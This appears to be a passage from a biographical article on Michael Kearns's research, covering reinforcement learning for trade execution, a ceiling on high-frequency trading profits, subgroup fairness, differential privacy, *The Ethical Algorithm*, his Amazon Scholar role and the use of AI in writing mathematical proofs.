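*Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (2006), by Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, is about how to carry out a trade after the investment decision has been made. For example, a fund might need to sell 10,000 shares within two minutes at the best price it can get.

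On an electronic exchange, buyers and sellers post limit orders, each with a quantity and the worst price they will accept. The exchange keeps these in an order book with the best prices first. A seller in a hurry can accept the prices buyers have posted, but a large sale soon uses up the best offers and moves on to worse ones. A patient seller can post a higher price and wait, but may not find a buyer before the deadline. Nevmyvaka and colleagues used a compromise called "submit and leave" as their main benchmark. The seller posts all the shares at one well-chosen price, waits, and sells whatever is left at market prices when time runs out.

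Their algorithm could revise its price during the sale. In the basic version, its state was the time left and the number of shares left. With four decision points in two minutes and four levels of inventory, it acted every 30 seconds and counted its 10,000 shares in blocks of 2,500. Its action was a new price for all the unsold shares, set relative to the lowest price any other seller was asking. The cost was the shortfall against selling every share at the opening midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Nobody can achieve that ideal, but it allows comparison across stocks.

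The algorithm learned by working backwards from the deadline. With no time left, it had to sell at market prices, so it could directly calculate the cost of selling any number of remaining shares. For one step earlier, it tried every price at each point in the historical data, worked out what would have sold, and added the cost already calculated for the unsold shares. It repeated this until it reached the start. During training, Nevmyvaka and colleagues assumed that the algorithm's own orders would not change the market, so they could reuse each moment of history for every combination of time and shares remaining, as if the algorithm had 10,000 shares left or 2,500.

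The data came from INET, an electronic exchange that handled a significant share of trading in NASDAQ stocks, and covered Amazon, Qualcomm and NVIDIA for 18 months. The team used the first 12 months, which supplied about 45,000 two-minute episodes, for training and the last six for testing. They tried orders of 5,000 and 10,000 shares and deadlines of two and eight minutes.

Using only time and inventory, the learned strategies cut trading costs by 27 to 35.5 percent compared with submit and leave. They priced more aggressively as the deadline approached and when many shares remained. If submit and leave cost a tenth of a percent on a $270,000 sale, or $270, a 35.5 percent reduction would save about $96, which adds up for an institution that trades all day.

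Adding three market variables (the gap between the best buying and selling prices, the cost of selling everything immediately, and the recent direction of trading) cut the remaining cost by another 12.85 percent on average. The imbalance between the quantities on offer from buyers and sellers contributed almost nothing (0.13 percent), because it predicted costs but did not change the best price to post.

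Nevmyvaka and colleagues put the total improvement at "50% or more" in their results and at "as much as 50%" in their introduction. The average figures support the more cautious wording, since a saving of 35.5 percent followed by one of 12.85 percent comes to about 44 percent. These results came from a simulation that left out fees and delays. In the test period, the algorithm's orders used up other traders' offers, but those offers came from historical records, so the traders could not react. The method stored the best action for each of at most a thousand or so states in a table, where later researchers have used neural networks.

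### A ceiling on high-frequency profits

By 2010, US regulators and Congress were investigating high-frequency trading, in which firms use fast computers to buy and sell within seconds or less. Critics feared that these firms were profiting at the expense of slower investors. In *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010), Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka asked how much money firms could make from high-frequency trading.

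They considered only "aggressive" trading, which accepts prices that others have posted. An aggressive trader buys at the sellers' price and later sells at the buyers' lower price, so the trade loses money unless the price rises enough in the meantime. In one Microsoft order book, the two prices were $24.069 and $24.062. If that gap stays the same, the price must rise by more than 0.7 cents for the trader to profit, and moves of that size are rarer over a hundredth of a second than over ten seconds.

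To find the most that anyone could earn, Kearns and colleagues simulated a trader who knew the future. The trader could buy or sell any number of shares up to 100 times a second, but had to reverse each trade after a fixed holding period. It made only trades that would be profitable, paid no fees, and never moved the market. It could profit from the same offer repeatedly, because the simulation put the offer back after each trade.

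Using every order on NASDAQ in 2008 for 19 heavily traded stocks, they found a maximum profit of $3.4 billion with a ten-second holding period and $62,000 with a ten-millisecond one. They then scaled the results up to other exchanges, which roughly doubled them, and to 6,279 US stocks, using a curve that relates profit to how often a stock's best price or quantity changes. The totals for 2008 were $21.3 billion at ten seconds and $21 million at ten milliseconds. Even the larger figure is less than 0.05 percent of the $52 trillion of shares traded that year.

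The assumptions are so generous that real profits must have been far smaller. Ordinary fees alone would have taken about two-thirds of the $3.4 billion. Kearns and colleagues thought a real trader would do extremely well to spot a tenth of the opportunities, which would reduce the market-wide total to about $2.1 billion. That fraction is their guess, but the result falls within the range of $1.5 billion to $3 billion a year for aggressive trading in an outside estimate they cite.

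The $21.3 billion estimate is less reliable as a strict maximum. Only about $7.3 billion of it comes from the 19 stocks, after the adjustment for other exchanges, and the remaining two-thirds, roughly, depends on the fitted curve. Letting the trader choose the best holding period for each trade would also have raised profits, though by less than half in preliminary tests.

The figure also excludes market-making, a common strategy in which a firm posts offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference, so it is not a limit on high-frequency trading as a whole. Kearns and colleagues argued, but did not test, that posting offers can only improve the market for everyone else, and that the public concern was therefore really about aggressive trading. The paper lists only Penn as the authors' affiliation, although by Kearns's own dates he and Nevmyvaka were managing money at SAC Capital when it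 appeared. Readers following the regulatory debate had reason to want to know that. The calculation uses commercially available data, so others could check it.

### Honours and service

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence made Kearns a fellow in 2003. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2012, and ACM named him a fellow in 2014 for contributions to machine learning, artificial intelligence, algorithmic game theory and computational social science. In 2021 he became a member of the National Academy of Sciences, with computer and information sciences as his primary section and applied mathematical sciences as his secondary section. He also lists himself as a fellow of the Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory, without giving a date.

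As of May 2026, Kearns chaired the National Academy's computer and information sciences section and sat on the editorial board of its *Proceedings*. He was also a member, and former chair, of the committee that chooses the winners of ACM's Turing Award, and he served on the US Commerce Department's advisory committee on emerging technology. From 2002 to 2008 he belonged to, and eventually chaired, a study group on information science for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He has also advised FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, on market surveillance.

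## Algorithmic ethics and the Amazon role

Kearns was still working in finance when his research at Penn turned to the harm that accurate algorithms can do. In 2016 he, Roth, Matthew Joseph and Jamie Morgenstern proposed a standard of fairness for individuals, under which an algorithm must not favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. To ensure this, they had to make strong assumptions about how qualifications relate to the data. Most researchers instead compared averages across a few large groups, such as men and women, which required no such assumptions but guaranteed little to any one person.

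### Fair to each group, unfair to their combinations

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Roth, Seth Neel and Steven Wu looked for an intermediate definition of fairness. Neel and Wu both took their doctorates with Kearns. The paper's example is a population split evenly by race and by sex, with a classifier (a rule that sorts people into two classes) that accepts only black men and white women.

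| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier rejects every black woman and every white man, yet its rejection rates are the same for men as for women, and for black people as for white people.

Subgroup fairness requires a fairness measure to hold across many overlapping groups, including those defined by combinations of protected attributes such as race and sex. It can't cover every conceivable group, because the people a classifier wrongly rejects are also a group, so any imperfect classifier would fail. Kearns and colleagues therefore counted only groups that a simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes.

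For each group, they multiply its share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The result must not exceed a chosen limit, γ. Black women in the example are a quarter of the population and have a gap of 50 points, which gives 0.125. They weight the gap by group size because chance alone can produce large gaps in small groups, but this also gives small groups less protection. With γ at 0.01, a group that makes up a quarter of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 4 points, while one that makes up 2 percent can differ by up to 50.

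Checking one group is easy, but the number of groups doubles with each protected attribute, and 20 attributes give more than a million. The data needed grows only modestly, so the difficulty is computational. Kearns and colleagues showed that auditing is a learning problem. The auditor treats the classifier's decisions as labels and tries to predict them from the protected attributes alone. In the example, predictions based only on race are right half the time, as are predictions based only on sex. The guess "accepted if a black man, otherwise rejected" is right 75 percent of the time. For a classifier that accepts half the population, they proved that the auditor can do better than guessing whenever some group is treated unfairly, and that doing so reveals such a group.

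Finding that edge is called weak agnostic learning. A slight advantage is enough, as in weak learning, and "agnostic" means that no available rule has to fit the labels perfectly. The idea comes partly from a 1994 paper by Kearns, Schapire and Linda Sellie. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find such an edge, even when the groups are simple conjunctions of yes-or-no attributes, so no efficient audit can always succeed.

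Like the hardness results in Kearns's thesis, this one concerns the worst case. Ordinary learning methods often work on real data, and wherever they can learn a classifier's decisions, they can also audit them. If such an audit finds a mistreated group, anyone can confirm the finding by calculating that group's acceptance rate, but an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove the classifier fair, because it may have missed a group.

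The team set up a game between two algorithms to train a fairer classifier. In each round, the Learner picks the classifier with the lowest error after penalties for unfairness. The Auditor then looks for the group that the classifiers chosen so far have treated worst, and adds a penalty for treating that group unfairly. The finished system picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

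They tried this on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which were in the top 30 percent for violent crime. They aimed to equalise false positive rates, the share of lower-crime communities wrongly flagged as high-crime, across groups defined by 18 protected attributes, mostly measures of racial make-up. The game produced options ranging from 21 percent error with no unfairness to 12 percent error with an unfairness of 0.025, compared with about 30 percent error from always predicting low crime. An unfairness of 0.025 would permit a 10-point gap for a group whose lower-crime communities made up a quarter of the data. The team left the choice among these options to "stakeholders or policymakers".

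These results are a demonstration rather than a test of fairness to people. The records describe whole communities, the team measured performance on its training data, and "no unfairness" means an auditor using linear regression found none. The same four researchers then ran experiments on four data sets. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), they found that classifiers that satisfy fairness constraints on single attributes often violate them substantially for combinations of attributes.

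### Privacy with a number attached

Kearns and Roth hoped that fairness research would develop as differential privacy had since Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Until then, organisations had mostly relied on deleting names from data to protect privacy. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a doctoral student at MIT, showed how little protection this gave. She bought the voter rolls of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20, matched them against supposedly anonymous hospital records, and sent the state's governor his own medical file.

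Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data changes the probability of any output of an analysis only slightly. The probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For example, an employer could add a suitable random number to the average salary before publishing it. This hides any one person's salary, but with enough employees the average is still accurate.

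In the local form of differential privacy, people randomise their own data before anyone collects it. Gossett (2021), reviewing *The Ethical Algorithm*, explains the book's example of a survey about cheating on taxes. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If 10 percent of people cheat, about 30 percent will answer "yes". Doubling that figure and subtracting 50 percentage points recovers the 10 percent. This method needs about nine times as many people as a direct survey for the same precision.

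A cheat is three times as likely as an honest taxpayer to say "yes", whatever else an observer knows, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Gossett's figure of 25 percent for the chance that a "yes" comes from an honest person is correct only if half the population cheats. If 10 percent cheat, the chance is 75 percent.

The coin flips reverse a quarter of all answers at random, which is equivalent to 25 percent label noise, and the survey corrects for it just as Kearns's noise-tolerant learners did at Bell Labs. More generally, Shiva Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved in 2008 that, apart from polynomial differences in the resources required, an algorithm can learn exactly the same rules under local differential privacy as it can from statistical queries. Efficient learners of this kind therefore cannot learn parity functions.

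### *The Ethical Algorithm*

Kearns and Roth presented this research to general readers in *The Ethical Algorithm* (Oxford University Press, 2019). They argue that most documented cases of algorithmic bias did not come from bad intentions. In *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), a summary of the book's research agenda, they explain that machine learning searches for the model that does best on a stated objective, usually some version of average error or profit, and that there is no reason to expect that model to have any other virtue.

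Training a model to minimize average error puts minorities at a disadvantage. If a group is a tenth of the population, cutting its error rate by 10 points improves the average about as much as cutting everyone else's by 1.1 points. A model that can't fit both groups well will therefore fit the majority. Hiding race or sex from the algorithm doesn't reliably fix this, because other data usually reveal them. It can also increase the disparity by forcing one model onto groups that need different ones.

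They propose defining the desired value mathematically and building it into the algorithm as a constraint. *The algorithmic trade-off between accuracy and ethics*, in strategy+business, quotes the book's phrase for this approach, "to fix them from the inside".

Such constraints can make decisions less accurate, which the book illustrates with loans to two imaginary races, Circles and Squares. Suppose 80 of 100 Circles and 40 of 100 Squares would repay, and the lender knows exactly who they are. Statistical parity, one definition of fairness, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. If the lender approves 60 of each, it turns away 20 Circles who would have repaid and lends to 20 Squares who will default. This also violates another reasonable definition of fairness, equal rates of wrongful rejection, because the lender rejects a quarter of the creditworthy Circles and none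 of the creditworthy Squares.

Kearns and Roth say that mathematics can map such trade-offs but that choosing among them is a policy decision with no universal answer. They also think society may never want algorithms to make some decisions, such as whether to kill someone, even if algorithms would make them better than people. They concede that most of the research studies algorithms in isolation, although unfairness usually arises in the larger systems around them. They also concede that transparency, accountability and AI safety still lack convincing definitions.

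Andrei Rogobete of the Centre for Enterprise, Markets & Ethics recommends the book in *“The Ethical Algorithm” by Michael Kearns & Aaron Roth*, but complains that Kearns and Roth can be "overly zealous" in viewing the world through computer science. Rogobete also asks whether people can agree on social values at all, and who should determine them. The Cato Institute's reviewer, in *The Ethical Algorithm*, was disappointed by the book's short final chapter, which ends abruptly with a "case-by-case" approach.

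Kearns and Roth do not seem to have replied to either review. Their 2020 summary answers part of Rogobete's objection by stating that no formal definition captures everything people mean by privacy or fairness, and that the choice of trade-off is not theirs to make. It doesn't explain who should choose, or how. Others have given that question more weight. Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim called for democratic oversight of AI by all members of society, in an essay described in The Hastings Center's *Award-Winning Essay*. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, reject the fairness approach altogether and would replace it with repair and redress for people harmed by algorithms.

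### What they asked of regulators

Companies can choose not to build values into their algorithms, so Kearns and Roth also argued for outside enforcement in *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, a policy briefing for the Brookings Institution. Their main complaint was that US regulation acts after harm is done. The Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy violations that newspapers had uncovered, but the settlement contained almost no technical means of preventing more. Academics and journalists did most algorithm audits, one study at a time and often in breach of the companies' terms of service.

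Kearns and Roth wanted regulators to have continuous, automated access to companies' models. A regulator could submit carefully designed queries and measure the results without seeing any code. If a credit card gave women lower limits than men, for example, the regulator could find out in a confidential experiment.

Kearns and Roth expected companies to object that this would expose trade secrets. They proposed giving access only to regulators, as in finance, where agencies already see trading data detailed enough to reveal a hedge fund's strategy. Kearns knew that system from both sides, having run trading teams and advised FINRA. A second objection was that bias can come from several parties at once. One study found that Google showed advertisements for science and technology jobs to men more often than to women, partly because advertisers paid more for women's clicks. Kearns and Roth replied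 that measuring such a bias is still the first step towards understanding it. They accepted a third objection, that the agencies had few staff with the necessary training, and said the agencies would have to change.

The briefing makes auditing sound easier than it is. Comparing false positive rates between two groups does take only "a small number of averages", as the briefing says, but a regulator checking every combination of attributes would face the computational problem in Kearns's own paper. The regulator would also need information that queries to a model can't provide, such as whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans.

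### Inside Amazon

Kearns became an Amazon Scholar in June 2020, about five months after he and Roth discussed their proposals at Brookings. In *Michael Kearns*, an Amazon Science interview about the appointment, he said he hoped to work on fairness and privacy in the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its consumer products, and to deal with regulators and policymakers. He now describes a narrower role, working on fairness, privacy and other "responsible AI" topics within AWS. Neither account covers his hours, his pay or his right to publish.

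Two AWS launches fall within that remit. In December 2022 the company introduced AI service cards, public documents that describe an AI service's intended uses, limitations and fairness test results. In November 2023 it added differential privacy to AWS Clean Rooms, a service that lets companies analyse their combined data without showing one another the underlying records. Kearns lists both among the press coverage connected with his work but doesn't specify what he contributed, so it would be a mistake to credit him with designing them. His essays for the company's science website are more clearly his own.

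In one of these, Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild* (2023), Kearns and Roth write that they had expected to apply their definitions and algorithms, but found that these were only one part of the job. Much of the research, including their own paper on subgroups, assumes that the data list each person's race or sex. Speech recordings don't come with these labels, and they thought it might be unwise to guess a speaker's race from the sound. Accents are easier to detect and affect transcription more directly, so AWS collected speech from people with many accents and compared how often its software got words wrong. It also tested by race and gender, using data from speakers who had reported their own.

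They also learned that a developer can't foresee every use of its product. For example, a hospital might use the transcription service on a floor where new imaging equipment hums at an unusual frequency. The hum could increase errors, more for some accents than for others, even though the service had passed all of Amazon's tests.

The third lesson came from outsiders who test companies' AI and publish the faults they find. Kearns and Roth acknowledged that they had received such publicity themselves, but called this activism healthy. They favoured "bias bounties", which reward people for finding groups that a model treats badly, as software companies already reward people who report security flaws. Bounties help address the difficulty of auditing because different teams tend to look at different groups.

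*The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (2019) describes a broader suspicion that companies present themselves as driven by values while deploying algorithms that are too often biased and opaque. This criticism concerns companies rather than the scholars they hire. Kearns and Roth partly answer it in their essay, where they welcome outside scrutiny and say that working at AWS changed their research agenda for the better. But they don't repeat their call for regulators to have standing access to companies' models, and refer instead to voluntary commitments on external testing that Amazon had made to the White House. An essay on an employer's website is weak evidence that they had changed their minds, but readers should know that they were Amazon Scholars when they wrote it and not when they called for regulators to have access.

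### Agents and proofs

In 2025 Kearns turned to agentic AI, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. That summer he gave interviews on common-sense reasoning in AI agents and on public concern about AI, and in September he wrote about the scientific frontiers of agentic AI for Amazon Science. *The Ethical Algorithm* touches on the singularity, a hypothetical future in which machines become smarter than people, but Kearns seems to have made no separate public statement on catastrophic risk from AI.

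He has written in more detail about AI's effect on his own profession. In March 2026 he and Roth published *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* on Amazon Science, an essay about a 50-page paper they had written with AI tools the previous summer. The paper took three weeks instead of the usual months. It concerns a network of learning agents, each with access to only some features of a shared data set. Kearns and Roth suspected that if a long enough chain of agents covered all the features between them, some agent in the chain would get close to the best linear model for the full data. They gave the AI this claim and a sketch of why it should be true, and it wrote out the definitions and the proof. It also proved a useful intermediate result they had not known about, which simplified the argument.

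They compared using the AI to working with a smart, well-read colleague who sometimes makes mistakes. By their estimate, its proofs were right "perhaps only three-quarters of the time", though an expert who spotted an error could often get the AI to fix it. The tools could quickly write complex code but then fail for hours to print the number of the current step. They added that AI had contributed ideas crucial to the results of more recent papers.

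An expert can work with a 25 percent error rate, but Kearns and Roth worried about how future researchers would become experts. Doctoral students learn to recognise a promising argument by struggling through the details, which AI now supplies on request. Kearns and Roth suggested making junior researchers write some papers without AI, much as children learn arithmetic without calculators.

They were also worried about peer review. They see its main purpose as directing the research community's limited attention to the most promising work, and AI makes it easy to produce polished papers that are wrong or uninteresting. As a short-term measure, they proposed automating correctness checks so that reviewers could concentrate on whether a result matters.

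Their error rate applies to the tools available by March 2026, and AI has improved quickly since. By that autumn, it was producing proofs of long-open problems, some in a form that a computer can check. Kearns and Roth had given this kind of formal verification as an example of the automated checks they wanted. Where it is available, a referee no longer has to look for mistakes in the proof and can spend the time judging whether the result is interesting, a judgment Kearns and Roth wanted to reserve for people.
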